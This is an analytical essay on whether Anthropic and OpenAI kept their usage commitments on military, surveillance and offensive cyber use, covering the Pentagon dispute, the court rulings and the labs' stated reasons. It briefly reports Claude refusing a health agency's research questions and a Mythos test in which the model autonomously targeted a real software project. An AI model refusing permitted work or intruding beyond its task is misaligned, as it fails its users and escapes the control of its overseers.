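Before checking a lab's conduct against a commitment, an assessor needs to know whom the commitment binds, which models and customers it covers, what exceptions it allows and who may change it. The version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* online in late November 2026 shows why these details matter.

The policy binds anyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's products, including people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or another company's software. If a user breaks a rule, Anthropic may suspend that user's access, but it doesn't promise to. A customer's violation is therefore not automatically a broken promise by Anthropic, but it becomes one if Anthropic has told the public that it forbids a use and then knowingly permits it.

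Anthropic's policy applies the same rules to every customer unless a contract changes them. One clause lets Anthropic agree on different restrictions with certain governments, to suit the customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The policy does not require Anthropic to get outside approval for such an exception or to announce it. Anthropic can also rewrite the policy, so an assessor has to find the version that was in force when the conduct occurred.

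In the Ferry case, the policy forbids users to discover or exploit vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation. The foreign ministry owns the file server and has authorised nothing. An American agency that used Claude to break in would violate the policy just as a thief would, even if it acted lawfully under American law, because only the owner's permission counts. It would comply only if Anthropic had written an exception into the agency's contract. Whether the break-in contradicts anything Anthropic has agreed to therefore depends on that contract, which outsiders usually can't read.

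### Anthropic's ban on hacking

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, before Anthropic's usage policy had a section on breaking into computers and networks. Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025) announced that section, which took effect on 15 September 2025, and cited rapid advances in what models can do on their own.

*Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026), an Anthropic help page dated 16 March, describes the exceptions available to governments. For example, Anthropic may allow carefully selected agencies to use its models for foreign intelligence analysis. In choosing agencies, the company considers the model's suitability, the safeguards, the agency's legal authority, its willingness to keep talking to Anthropic, and how far independent and democratic bodies oversee it. All other restrictions remain, including the bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance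 and malicious cyber operations. The exceptions apply only to models at AI Safety Level 2, a low level on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model is.

By January 2026, the usage policy for the companies that deliver Claude to the Pentagon permitted offensive cyber operations, along with foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, records this as an undisputed fact. Two months later, the help page still presented the ban on malicious cyber operations as untouched, so a reader would conclude that no government may hack with Claude.

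There are several ways to reconcile the two texts. Anthropic may reserve the word "malicious" for criminals and hostile states, so that an operation ordered by the US government doesn't count. That would fit the help page but not the usage policy, which depends only on whether the system's owner gave permission. The help page may also be out of date, or describe standard terms while the Pentagon negotiated its own. The current usage policy offers some support for this, because its clause on government contracts doesn't list any bans that always apply and isn't restricted to Level 2 models.

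Whatever the explanation, the ban remained in the text that the public could read but not in the Pentagon's policy. Anthropic did not keep the exception entirely secret. In a February 2026 statement, summarised in AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic reaffirms US defence commitment after cutting off China-linked access*, it listed cyber operations among defence and intelligence agencies' uses of Claude. Still, anyone who relied on the help page alone had a false picture of what Anthropic permits.

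The court's finding is much better evidence than the anonymous accounts of the NSA's work, but it only concerns what an agency was permitted to do, which the agency may never have done. The finding also describes a policy from before Anthropic announced Mythos. Nobody has published the terms on which the NSA holds that model. If Mythos ranks above Level 2, the help page rules out any exception for it, so the NSA's reported search for weaknesses in foreign networks would require terms that contradict the page.

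### The Pentagon dispute and the two refusals

The restrictions that Anthropic did defend came under pressure in autumn 2025, when it began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told the company to remove every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but refused to drop those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon's version of the usage policy had always prohibited both.

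Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not foresee. Scientific American's *How Anthropic’s safety-first ethos collided with the Pentagon* gives the example of the US government's bulk collection of phone records. After Edward Snowden's disclosures, the government defended the program on the ground that records of who called whom deserved less protection than the calls themselves. Human analysts could search only some of those records, whereas an AI system could map the contacts of a whole population. On weapons, Anthropic argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given the consequences of a mistake. Better models could remove that objection, but they would strengthen the one to surveillance.

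The exact scope of both limits is unclear. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University told Scientific American that many lawyers are trying to work out what illegal surveillance of Americans means. Peter Asaro, who campaigns for limits on military robots, pointed to Israeli systems that reportedly generate long lists of targets for a human to approve. Such a system does much of the targeting, but a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without supervision doesn't cover it. The reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran may likewise be compatible with Anthropic's refusal if people made the decisions.

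The Pentagon objected more to a supplier setting any limits than to the limits themselves. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, put this case best in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He argued that a company may decline the government's business, but it can't embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Michael claimed that Anthropic had wanted the Pentagon to call for permission whenever it needed an exception during an operation. Amodei replied that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

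American forces reportedly used Claude, through Palantir, in the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive then asked Palantir whether Claude had been used. The question added to the Pentagon's distrust because officials took it as disapproval, which Anthropic denies.

On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, then gave it until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply what national security requires. These threats seem inconsistent, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to the military and the other that it is indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47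 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month transition for the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth barred military contractors from any business with the company. The formal supply-chain risk designation is dated 3 March. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language with the comment "I think we are very close here."

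### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws at once, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. The August ruling in its favour therefore resolved only one of them.

That designation rested on a procurement law that defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. It also held that the government had denied the company a hearing and that the measures were unlawful retaliation for its public criticism. By then, the government had largely abandoned its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once the military had installed it, and argued instead that it could not trust the company. Judge Rita Lin found that argument hard to reconcile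 with the government's continuing talks with Anthropic about Mythos.

The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, has a broader definition, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data or otherwise manipulate it (Mondaq, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, 2026). In April, the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) declined to suspend Anthropic's designation under this law while it considered the case, although it accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, 2026). It upheld the designation on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

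The vote was two to one. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority and Judge Karen Henderson dissented. The majority thought it enough that Claude might fail the military at a critical moment, whatever its maker intended. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Henderson read the law as requiring malice, which nobody had shown.

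The courts also drew opposite conclusions from the same incidents. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and the Washington majority took this as evidence that it might also refuse during a battle. The California court identified the agency as the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and noted that it was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic promptly worked to fix the problem. The Washington majority also found no causal link between Anthropic's public advocacy and the designation, which it attributed to the failed contract talks. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes this as inconsistent with the California finding of retaliation.

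On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the administration opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive. The surviving designation remains in force for now, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defence contractors to treat it as binding.

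Michael repeated the Pentagon's view on television on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him complaining that Anthropic forbids using its software for battlefield management and weapons development. Both bans appear in the public usage policy. But according to the California order, Anthropic had agreed to drop all its restrictions except its two refusals. Michael may have been describing the terms for Anthropic's ordinary customers. If he meant the terms Anthropic offered the Pentagon, his account conflicts with the court's.

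Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic kept its promises, but the litigation is good evidence on that question. The Pentagon's case depends on Anthropic having refused to remove its limits, so even the company's opponent confirms that it held to them. Anthropic did so at financial risk, telling the Washington court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The ruling makes it riskier for other labs to set such limits, since the government may now treat a contractual restriction as a security risk in itself.

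### Why foreign hacking was not a third refusal

Anthropic has never published a full explanation of why it refused two uses and accepted hacking. The simplest explanation is that the Pentagon's version of the usage policy already permitted offensive cyber operations before the talks broke down, so Anthropic had nothing left to refuse on hacking. But this doesn't explain why Anthropic had allowed those operations.

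One reason is Amodei's stated principle that Anthropic will support national defence in every way except those that "would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". Mass surveillance of a country's own citizens is typical of autocracies, whereas democracies and autocracies alike spy on foreign governments. On this principle, reading a foreign ministry's files would count as ordinary statecraft. The statement summarised by AI Spectrum India fits this reading, since in it Anthropic both supported lawful foreign intelligence and refused domestic surveillance.

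The principle works less well for disruption. An American operation that shut down a foreign hospital would not turn the United States into a surveillance state, but it would resemble attacks that American officials condemn when other countries carry them out. "Offensive cyber operations" covers both espionage and disruption, and the published record does not show that Anthropic permitted only one of them.

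Anthropic's second argument, about reliability, also seems to apply to hacking. The company refused autonomous weapons because a model's mistakes could be grave and its judgement was not good enough. A model that breaks into systems on its own can also make grave mistakes, as happened in the July test, when Mythos 5 targeted a real software project. The test took place after the refusals, so Anthropic could not have considered it in February, but it could have added a limit since. By analogy with the weapons refusal, it could require a person to approve each new system the model enters, without banning hacking altogether.

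Timing may explain part of the gap. Anthropic negotiated its Pentagon policy before it announced Mythos in April 2026, and at the time of the negotiations, offensive use of Claude would have meant something less powerful. But Amodei later said the company already had models of this class in February. Its leaders therefore knew, or should have known, what "offensive cyber operations" would soon include when they chose which two limits to defend.

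Foreign hacking can also bear on the lab's refusal of domestic surveillance. Suppose an agency uses the Ferry flaw to copy ten years of a ministry's correspondence, and a model sorts it. The files include visa applications from thousands of Americans. Amodei had warned the Pentagon that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Whether sorting these files counts as mass surveillance of Americans depends on the wording of a contract, so an assessor should ask how it treats Americans' data found abroad before concluding that foreign hacking is consistent with the refusal.

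### What OpenAI has promised

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned military use outright, which was a broader limit than either of Anthropic's refusals. The company changed that commitment by deleting the ban before it took contracts with the Pentagon and NATO. That work would have contradicted the old policy but breaks no promise in the new one.

OpenAI's remaining wording was looser than Anthropic's in at least one respect. In 2025, Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* noted that OpenAI restricted the "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may allow any monitoring that the law authorises. Anthropic's ban on hacking uses "authorised" differently, to mean permitted by the owner of the system. Readers should therefore check whose authorisation a lab's policy requires.

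OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. An OpenAI employee discussed the terms in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, a personal post on the blog Windows on Theory. According to the post, OpenAI and the Pentagon share the understanding that the models will not be used for domestic mass surveillance, including the analysis of commercially purchased data about Americans. The contract also prohibits using the models to direct lethal autonomous weapons. The employee doubts that this second limit required giving anything up, because a large model running in a distant data centre is poorly suited to steering a drone that has to survive jamming.

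On paper, the two labs ended up with much the same pair of limits, but Amodei did not think them equivalent. In an internal memo that leaked in March, he called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day his own company lost the Pentagon's business, which is a reason to be cautious about his claim. The contracts released so far are too heavily redacted to show whether he was right.

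More relevant to hacking, the post confirms that OpenAI will not work for the NSA or the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies for now, and adds that its leaders have promised to announce any change. The author welcomes this partly because the deal does not rule out mass surveillance of foreigners. The promise is unusually easy to test, since OpenAI would break it by supplying the NSA without an announcement, whereas doing so with one would only be a change of policy. OpenAI is not known to have made such an announcement, and there is no public evidence that it supplies the NSA.

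OpenAI's other relevant limit comes from its risk framework. Because GPT-6 Cyber is rated "Critical," only approved Daybreak Red customers can get it. The limit does not specify which states' agencies may qualify, so supplying a vetted government agency would be consistent with it.

### The calls for a pause or a slower pace

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, dropped the promise to pause unilaterally. In the same month, the company refused to give up its two limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude. Together, these decisions make it hard to describe Anthropic as simply principled or simply opportunistic. Anthropic announced the policy change and gave its reason, so an assessment should record the promise as "changed".

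Anthropic replaced the pledge mostly with advocacy. In June, around the time of its paper *When AI builds itself*, it conditionally suggested a slower pace, and in September Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside the labs, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

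The commitment on evaluators is the only one of these positions that a company can break by acting alone. Anthropic would contradict its June position if competitors accepted an enforceable slowdown and it then refused to join. Selling Mythos to the NSA does not contradict that position, because a country could in principle slow the development of new models while its agencies made full use of existing ones. The sale might make other countries less willing to agree to a slowdown, but that is a claim about the sale's effect and needs separate evidence.

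### The record on each kind of restraint

The table compares the labs' commitments with their known conduct up to late November 2026. "Changed" means a lab gave up or loosened a commitment, and "unknown" means the public evidence is not enough to tell whether the lab kept it.

| Restraint | Lab and commitment | Finding | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Anthropic: pause if safety measures fall behind | Changed | Version 3.0 of its policy dropped the unilateral pledge |
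| Development | OpenAI: safeguards that match a model's risk rating | Unknown | No outside check of the safeguards for its "Critical" cyber model is public |
| Release | Anthropic: keep Mythos Preview from the public | Kept | It went to selected organisations; general release of such models began in June |
| Release | OpenAI: restrict its strongest cyber models to approved customers | Kept | OpenAI's own account; no contrary evidence |
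| Use | Anthropic: no mass surveillance of Americans, no fully autonomous weapons | Kept | It refused to remove either limit, as both sides in court confirm |
| Use | Anthropic: no malicious cyber operations | Changed | The Pentagon's policy permitted offensive operations by January 2026; the terms for Mythos at the NSA are unknown |
| Use | OpenAI: no military use | Changed | It deleted the ban in January 2024 |
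| Use | OpenAI: no domestic mass surveillance, no autonomous weapons | Unknown | The contract is largely redacted |
| Use | OpenAI: announce any work with military intelligence agencies | Unknown | No announcement, and no evidence of such work |
| Pace | Anthropic: slow down if others do, under enforcement | Unknown | Nobody has met the conditions |
| Pace | Both labs: admit outside evaluators | Unknown | Too recent to judge |

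"Kept" in the row on Anthropic's two refusals means only that the company kept the limits in its terms. Anthropic cannot observe whether the military obeyed them. Google and xAI are missing because too little is public about what they promised on military hacking.

No row is marked "breached". That is partly to the labs' credit, but it is also because a lab that reserves the right to make exceptions and revise its policies will rarely break a commitment. The entry on malicious cyber operations comes closest. Anthropic had reserved the right to vary its rules for governments, so the Pentagon's exception breaks no term of the usage policy. But Anthropic also told the public on its help page that this ban would remain, so a critic could reasonably call the exception a breach. The entry is marked "changed" because the word "malicious" is ambiguous and Anthropic acknowledged cyber operations elsewhere.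 It would have to be marked "breached" if someone showed that Anthropic understood the page to cover state hacking and left it online anyway.

### The charge of selective virtue

Scott Rutter, a retired US Army lieutenant colonel, makes a broader accusation in *Selective Virtue* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Amodei has predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20 percent within one to five years, yet Anthropic builds and sells the technology as fast as it can. Rutter argues that a company that knowingly causes such harm to civilians has no moral authority to tell the military how it may use the same product.

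Rutter finds Anthropic's military record just as inconsistent. In December 2025, the company agreed to let its models be used for missile and cyber defence. Its models then supported the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, which struck more than 1,700 targets in its first 72 hours. He calls accepting this while objecting only to autonomous targeting and domestic spying "risk management dressed as moral philosophy". He wants a standing panel of industry, military, legal and civil-society members to write binding rules, so that limits on war don't depend on the Pentagon alone or on one founder's conscience.

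The best reply is that a lab does not break a limited promise by doing things the promise doesn't cover. Anthropic promised to keep its models out of two activities. It never promised to stay out of war, and a forecast of unemployment is not a promise to prevent it. A doctor who refuses to take part in executions is not a hypocrite for treating soldiers. People often draw moral lines within an activity. If only those who abstain from every harm may object to any, nearly everyone, including Rutter's panel, would have to stay silent.

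Rutter also overstates his case when he says that Amodei seeks only private contract terms and does not call for government rules on military AI. Anthropic's contracts did go further than its proposals for legislation, but Amodei publicly argued for hard limits on AI-enabled abuses by democracies in a January 2026 essay, which the California order cites.

The reply addresses only the accusation that Anthropic broke a promise. Anthropic could have kept all its promises because it chose convenient ones, and if it had refused only things that no customer wanted, its refusals would not be evidence of its principles. The dispute with the Pentagon counts against that suspicion, since the Pentagon wanted the restrictions gone badly enough to blacklist the company. But hacking is a harder case for Anthropic than the jobs that Rutter mostly discusses. The company's proposal for regulation ranks offensive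 cyber operations among four main categories of risk, and its reliability argument against autonomous weapons seems to apply to autonomous intrusion too. A critic can therefore ask why Anthropic considered the danger serious enough for legislation but did not limit it in the contract.

Opponents on the other side also use Anthropic's warnings against it. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that in November a Trump-aligned think tank urged the appeals court not to rehear the company's case, citing its statements about the threat that frontier models pose to the world. Rutter uses such warnings to argue that Anthropic lacks the standing to restrict the military, while the think tank uses them to support excluding it from defence work. Neither identifies a promise that Anthropic broke. A critic who wants to show a breach would do better to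 start with the help page on government exceptions and ask Anthropic what "malicious" meant on 16 March 2026.

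## Setting out the reasons labs give for supplying

A lab can keep all its promises and still do harm by supplying offensive cyber capability, so an assessor also has to examine its reasons for supplying it. Labs and their defenders give five reasons. Writing out the premises of each one shows what evidence would refute it.

Most of these reasons began as arguments for something else, such as building AI at all or selling it to a defence ministry. They often need another premise to justify helping an agency break into foreign networks. An assessor should add that premise openly and not credit the lab with arguing for it.

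### Adversaries will build it anyway

"If one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast," writes Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay of January 2026. He adds that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He is explaining why nobody can halt AI development, not why a spy agency should have a hacking model. TechSpot applies similar logic to the NSA: America's adversaries probably have hacking models of their own, so an early advantage matters. As an argument for supply, it goes like this:

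1. Rival states will soon have models that can break into well-defended systems, whatever this lab does.
2. By refusing to supply its own government, the lab would therefore protect nobody from those models.
3. A government that gets the capability first can do something valuable with its head start.
4. So the lab should supply its government.

The argument holds only if rivals are far enough behind for the head start to matter, but close enough that a refusal could not keep the capability out of use for long. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's summer 2026 podcast *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, estimated that American models were six to nine months ahead of Chinese ones. He thought the lead could be about 18 months if Chinese developers did not train their models on the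 answers of American ones, a practice called distillation. Sasha Baker, who holds the same post at OpenAI, guessed about six months. Even if these estimates are right, the effect of a refusal also depends on who else could supply the agency.

### Good defence needs good attack

The person close to Anthropic who told the Financial Times that an effective defence requires an effective offence did not, as far as the published accounts show, explain why. A charitable reconstruction is:

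1. Defenders can't protect a system well until they know how an attacker would break into it.
2. They learn this best by building attacks and using them.
3. What they learn reaches the people who maintain the exposed systems.
4. The protection gained outweighs the harm the attacks do.
5. So a lab that wants better defence should help its government attack.

The argument's weak point is the step from building an attack to using it. Anyone who relies on the argument to justify entering the foreign ministry's server has to show that practising on a private copy of Ferry is not enough.

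Amodei makes a more modest claim in the January essay, where he argues that only a defender with comparably powerful AI can keep up with an attacker's AI. This supports giving defenders strong models, but it doesn't require anyone to break into a foreign network. An assessor should therefore attribute the bolder claim to the anonymous source, not Anthropic.

### A careful supplier shapes the use

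The OpenAI employee who wrote about the Pentagon deal on Windows on Theory would rather see AI used for science and health care than for weapons or spying. If someone has to do such work, the author would prefer it to be another company. The post nevertheless finds some good in the contract, because it lets OpenAI build in its own safeguards and place its own engineers with the customer. In general form:

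1. The government will get a capable model from some lab.
2. The lab that supplies it can influence how the government uses it, through safeguards, engineers and a gradual rollout.
3. This lab would use that influence better than the likely alternative.
4. The influence prevents more harm than the supply adds.
5. So this lab should be the supplier.

The second premise is harder to satisfy for hacking than for surveillance. The post argues that safeguards needn't be perfect to prevent mass surveillance, because it happens on a mass scale. An intrusion into one ministry may take far fewer requests, so a safeguard that misses a few requests may miss the whole operation.

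### Amodei's case for a democratic lead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei already warned that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to repress their citizens in ways that would be extremely hard to undo. His two essays of 2026, the one from January and Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June, turn this worry into a case for arming democracies:

1. Powerful AI will largely decide which countries have military power. A country three years behind could resemble medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.
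2. An autocracy in the lead could dominate other countries and make repression at home almost permanent, because it would no longer need officials who might balk at their orders.
3. Only comparably powerful AI can counter this, and the leader may pull further ahead as its AI helps to build better AI.
4. Democratic governments offer the best chance of resisting, and they normally have safeguards against turning such tools on their own people.
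5. So AI companies should supply the defence and intelligence services of democracies, except for uses that would make them more like autocracies.

The January essay says outright that this is why Anthropic supplies those services. It also calls for democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Though the phrase doesn't mention hacking, it is the closest Amodei comes in these essays to endorsing offensive cyber operations. A month later, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei called the use of AI to defend democracies a matter of "existential importance". Anthropic's policy paper *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* adds that the political systems that lead in AI can shape the rules for everyone.

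The argument is strongest for a country that is already under attack. Amodei gives priority to Ukraine and to Taiwan, which faces cyberattacks. If a Ukrainian agency used a model to disable the computers that guide missiles at its cities, it would be directly defending people. The argument applies less well to routine American spying on a foreign ministry in peacetime, because its premises concern who dominates the world, and reading one ministry's files rarely determines that.

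In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark rejects the whole strategy, which its supporters call an "entente" of democracies. He calls it fundamentally flawed whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences, and against America's own security interests. Someone with no doubts about democracy could agree, because a race to build very powerful AI endangers even the winner if nobody yet knows how to control it.

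Amodei accepts that building AI carefully conflicts with staying ahead of autocracies. He proposes denying them advanced chips for a few years to give democracies time to be careful. But in January he wrote that American policymakers had largely rejected even the simple measures this path requires. Anthropic was therefore supplying the government without the conditions that its chief executive thought would make the race safer. A defender can reply that staying ahead matters even more if the race can't be slowed.

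Holding the lead in AI is also different from using it to break into computer systems. The United States could have the best models in the world and use them only to protect its own networks. Amodei's June essay lists what the coalition of democracies should provide for their mutual defence, including cyberdefences, drones and shared intelligence. Cyberattack is not on the list, although collecting intelligence may involve intrusion.

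Countries outside the coalition also have reason to worry. In a footnote to the January essay, Amodei concedes that if one country has the most powerful AI, others may be unable to defend their computers, even if the technology doesn't favour attackers. An official in Brazil or Indonesia could read that as a description of American power. Amodei's defenders can answer that these countries would be worse off if China led, but that wouldn't show they are safe from the United States.

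### When a democracy breaks its own rules

Amodei accepts that elected governments may behave badly. He likens armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also turn on it. He notes that AI needs so few people to operate that it could bypass the usual safeguards, some of which are already eroding in some democracies. His argument therefore supports supplying even an elected government only while its safeguards still work.

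The California court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic, which is unusual evidence for a company to have about its own government. The Washington court saw no retaliation in the designation it reviewed, and the mistreatment of a contractor is not evidence that the NSA misuses a model. Still, after winning such a ruling, Anthropic can't simply presume that its customer obeys the law. It needs a reason to trust the checks on the particular agency and use.

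The safeguards Amodei mentions are also poorly suited to limiting hacking of foreign targets. He cites the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which limits the military's role in domestic law enforcement. Both mainly protect people in the United States, so a government could comply fully with them and still shut down a hospital abroad.

AI also removes people who might have objected. Amodei warned in June that a drone army could carry out unlawful orders that trained professionals would be more likely to refuse. The same could happen in an intelligence service. If a model and two supervisors could run an operation that used to take 30 specialists, far fewer people would have a chance to protest or report it. Amodei proposes giving courts or a legal panel access to an off switch for autonomous weapons. He doesn't extend that proposal to models that break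 into computers, although the reasoning applies equally to them.

### Which allies qualify

The June essay proposes starting the coalition with like-minded democracies and later admitting other countries that meet its standards. Members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties, but each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The essay doesn't say who would judge whether a member still qualifies. This omission matters for hacking because a lab can cut off a government that turns authoritarian, but it can't take back the exploits that government has built or what its staff have learned.

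Anthropic's policy staff put the United States ahead of other democracies. Chhabra said in the podcast that the company's national security work serves the US government first, and its closest allies too. In testimony to the Senate, Chhabra (2025) said that AI companies have a responsibility to put America's national security first. This is usually compatible with defending democracies in general, but the two aims can conflict. Suppose the ministry that runs Ferry belongs to another democracy, which is negotiating a defence agreement with the United States. American officials might see a security advantage in reading the ministry's files, but the loss of trust would harm a coalition of democracies. Anthropic's published criteria for government exceptions don't resolve this conflict, because they concern the agency that uses the model, not the country the agency spies on.

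The US government can also overrule a lab that wants to arm allied democracies. In June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The order cited undefined national security concerns and, as described, covered Britons and Canadians as well as Chinese citizens.

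### Elected governments should decide

When the Pentagon demanded Claude for all lawful uses, it relied on a principle that many people find attractive:

1. Someone has to decide which uses of a powerful model are acceptable.
2. Voters can remove an elected government and courts can restrain it, whereas a company answers mainly to its owners.
3. The law expresses what such a government and its legislature permit.
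4. So a company should supply its model for any lawful use and set no limits of its own.

A milder version of the argument is only that a company should not be the sole judge. OpenAI's Sasha Baker took roughly that position in April 2026, when she said companies should not be the "sole determinants of who gets access to our tools". She was talking about who may use the company's cyber models for defence, not about hacking foreign states. OpenAI does not hold the stronger version, since it says its Pentagon contract rules out domestic mass surveillance.

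The principle is persuasive when applied to a company. A lab's executives are unelected and don't see the intelligence that a government sees. If Anthropic could forbid an operation that Congress had authorised, a few executives would be making foreign policy. Amodei himself counts AI companies among the actors who might abuse powerful AI, and says in the June essay that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of it.

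The principle defends only lawful uses, so on its face it does not cover a government that breaks its own rules. But a supplier can seldom tell when a government is doing so. The Windows on Theory post points out that the public might never have learned of the NSA's overreach without Edward Snowden. It also imagines a tax agency staffed by AI models that each carry out an apparently ordinary audit, without knowing that someone chose the target for political reasons. A hacking model could likewise receive a properly formatted order to enter a server belonging to the president's critics. Unless someone independent can check such orders, "lawful" in practice means whatever the government's lawyers have approved.

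Being legal doesn't make a use of AI ethical either, and Amodei gives two domestic examples. The government could probably record conversations in public places without violating the Constitution, and AI could use the recordings to infer citizens' loyalties. Agencies can also buy data that Americans have shared with private companies and analyse it in bulk. A company that waits for the law to change may meanwhile help build the kind of surveillance that the law is meant to prevent.

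Foreign hacking raises a different problem, because it is often lawful in one country and a crime in another. Officials at the ministry that uses Ferry can't vote for the American president and have little hope of winning a lawsuit in an American court. An election gives a government authority over its own citizens, but it is less clear why it should give that government any authority over foreigners. The usual defence is that no legislature has authority over all states, that nearly all states spy, and that foreigners have no vote in a company's decisions either. This shows that a company isn't a better legislator than the government, but not that it has a duty to take the work, since the law lets it decline most contracts.

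### Wide access and a small circle

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about how many defenders should have their strongest models. In April 2026, Gold reported in *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels* that OpenAI was opening its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to vetted government bodies, from federal agencies to local offices. Baker argued that everyone who needs cyber defence should have help, not only the largest companies. On this view, a town's water utility needs protection at least as much as a bank does but can't hire a team of experts.

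Anthropic limited Mythos to the organisations in Project Glasswing because it feared misuse, and argued that a slower approach was needed to restrain the arms race with hackers. ChinaTalk's *Mythos and National Power* describes Glasswing as an attempt at a private version of the US government's vulnerabilities equities process, the procedure for deciding whether to disclose software flaws or keep them secret. Anthropic chose who could look for flaws first, which gave the owners of the affected software time to fix them before the capability spread.

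Both companies want defenders to repair their systems before attackers get equally good models. OpenAI's approach depends on reliably vetting many organizations, each with employees whose passwords could be stolen. Anthropic's works only if the few organizations it selects maintain most of the software everyone else depends on. If Ferry's small maker is outside that group and nobody in the group uses the program, the hospitals remain exposed.

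Limiting access to a few organizations also doesn't necessarily limit a model to defensive use. According to anonymous sources, the organizations Anthropic gave access to included the NSA. A model is more useful to an agency for espionage when few others have it, because fewer people will find and fix the same flaws. Wide access would reduce that advantage, so OpenAI's policy may protect foreign ministries better than Anthropic's in this respect, if the ministries or their suppliers can get access.

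Baker's approach also has a drawback. She said OpenAI would take "some guidance from the White House" about where it wanted to drive the effort. That gives the company less power, but it lets the current administration, whose guidance is not law, influence which defenders come first.

The contrast has narrowed since April. Anthropic has widened Glasswing, and OpenAI reserves its most permissive models for approved customers. In the summer podcast, Chhabra said the US government now wanted models with weaker safeguards kept within trusted access programmes, so part of what each company had decided for itself became government policy.

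### Reasons that guided the decision and reasons that came later

An explanation that a lab gives after journalists expose a contract may be sincere, but it is weak evidence of why the lab signed. It helps to check when the lab first gave that reason, whether it has ever acted on it against its own interests, and whether the reason predicts what the lab refused to sell as well as what it sold.

By these standards, the belief in a democratic lead probably guided Anthropic. Amodei published it in 2024, long before Mythos. In September 2025 the company barred customers anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by Chinese entities, which meant turning away potential business. *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of the January essay by the blogger thezvi, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier statements and work. The belief also predicts what Anthropic did in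 early 2026, when it accepted foreign intelligence work and refused domestic surveillance.

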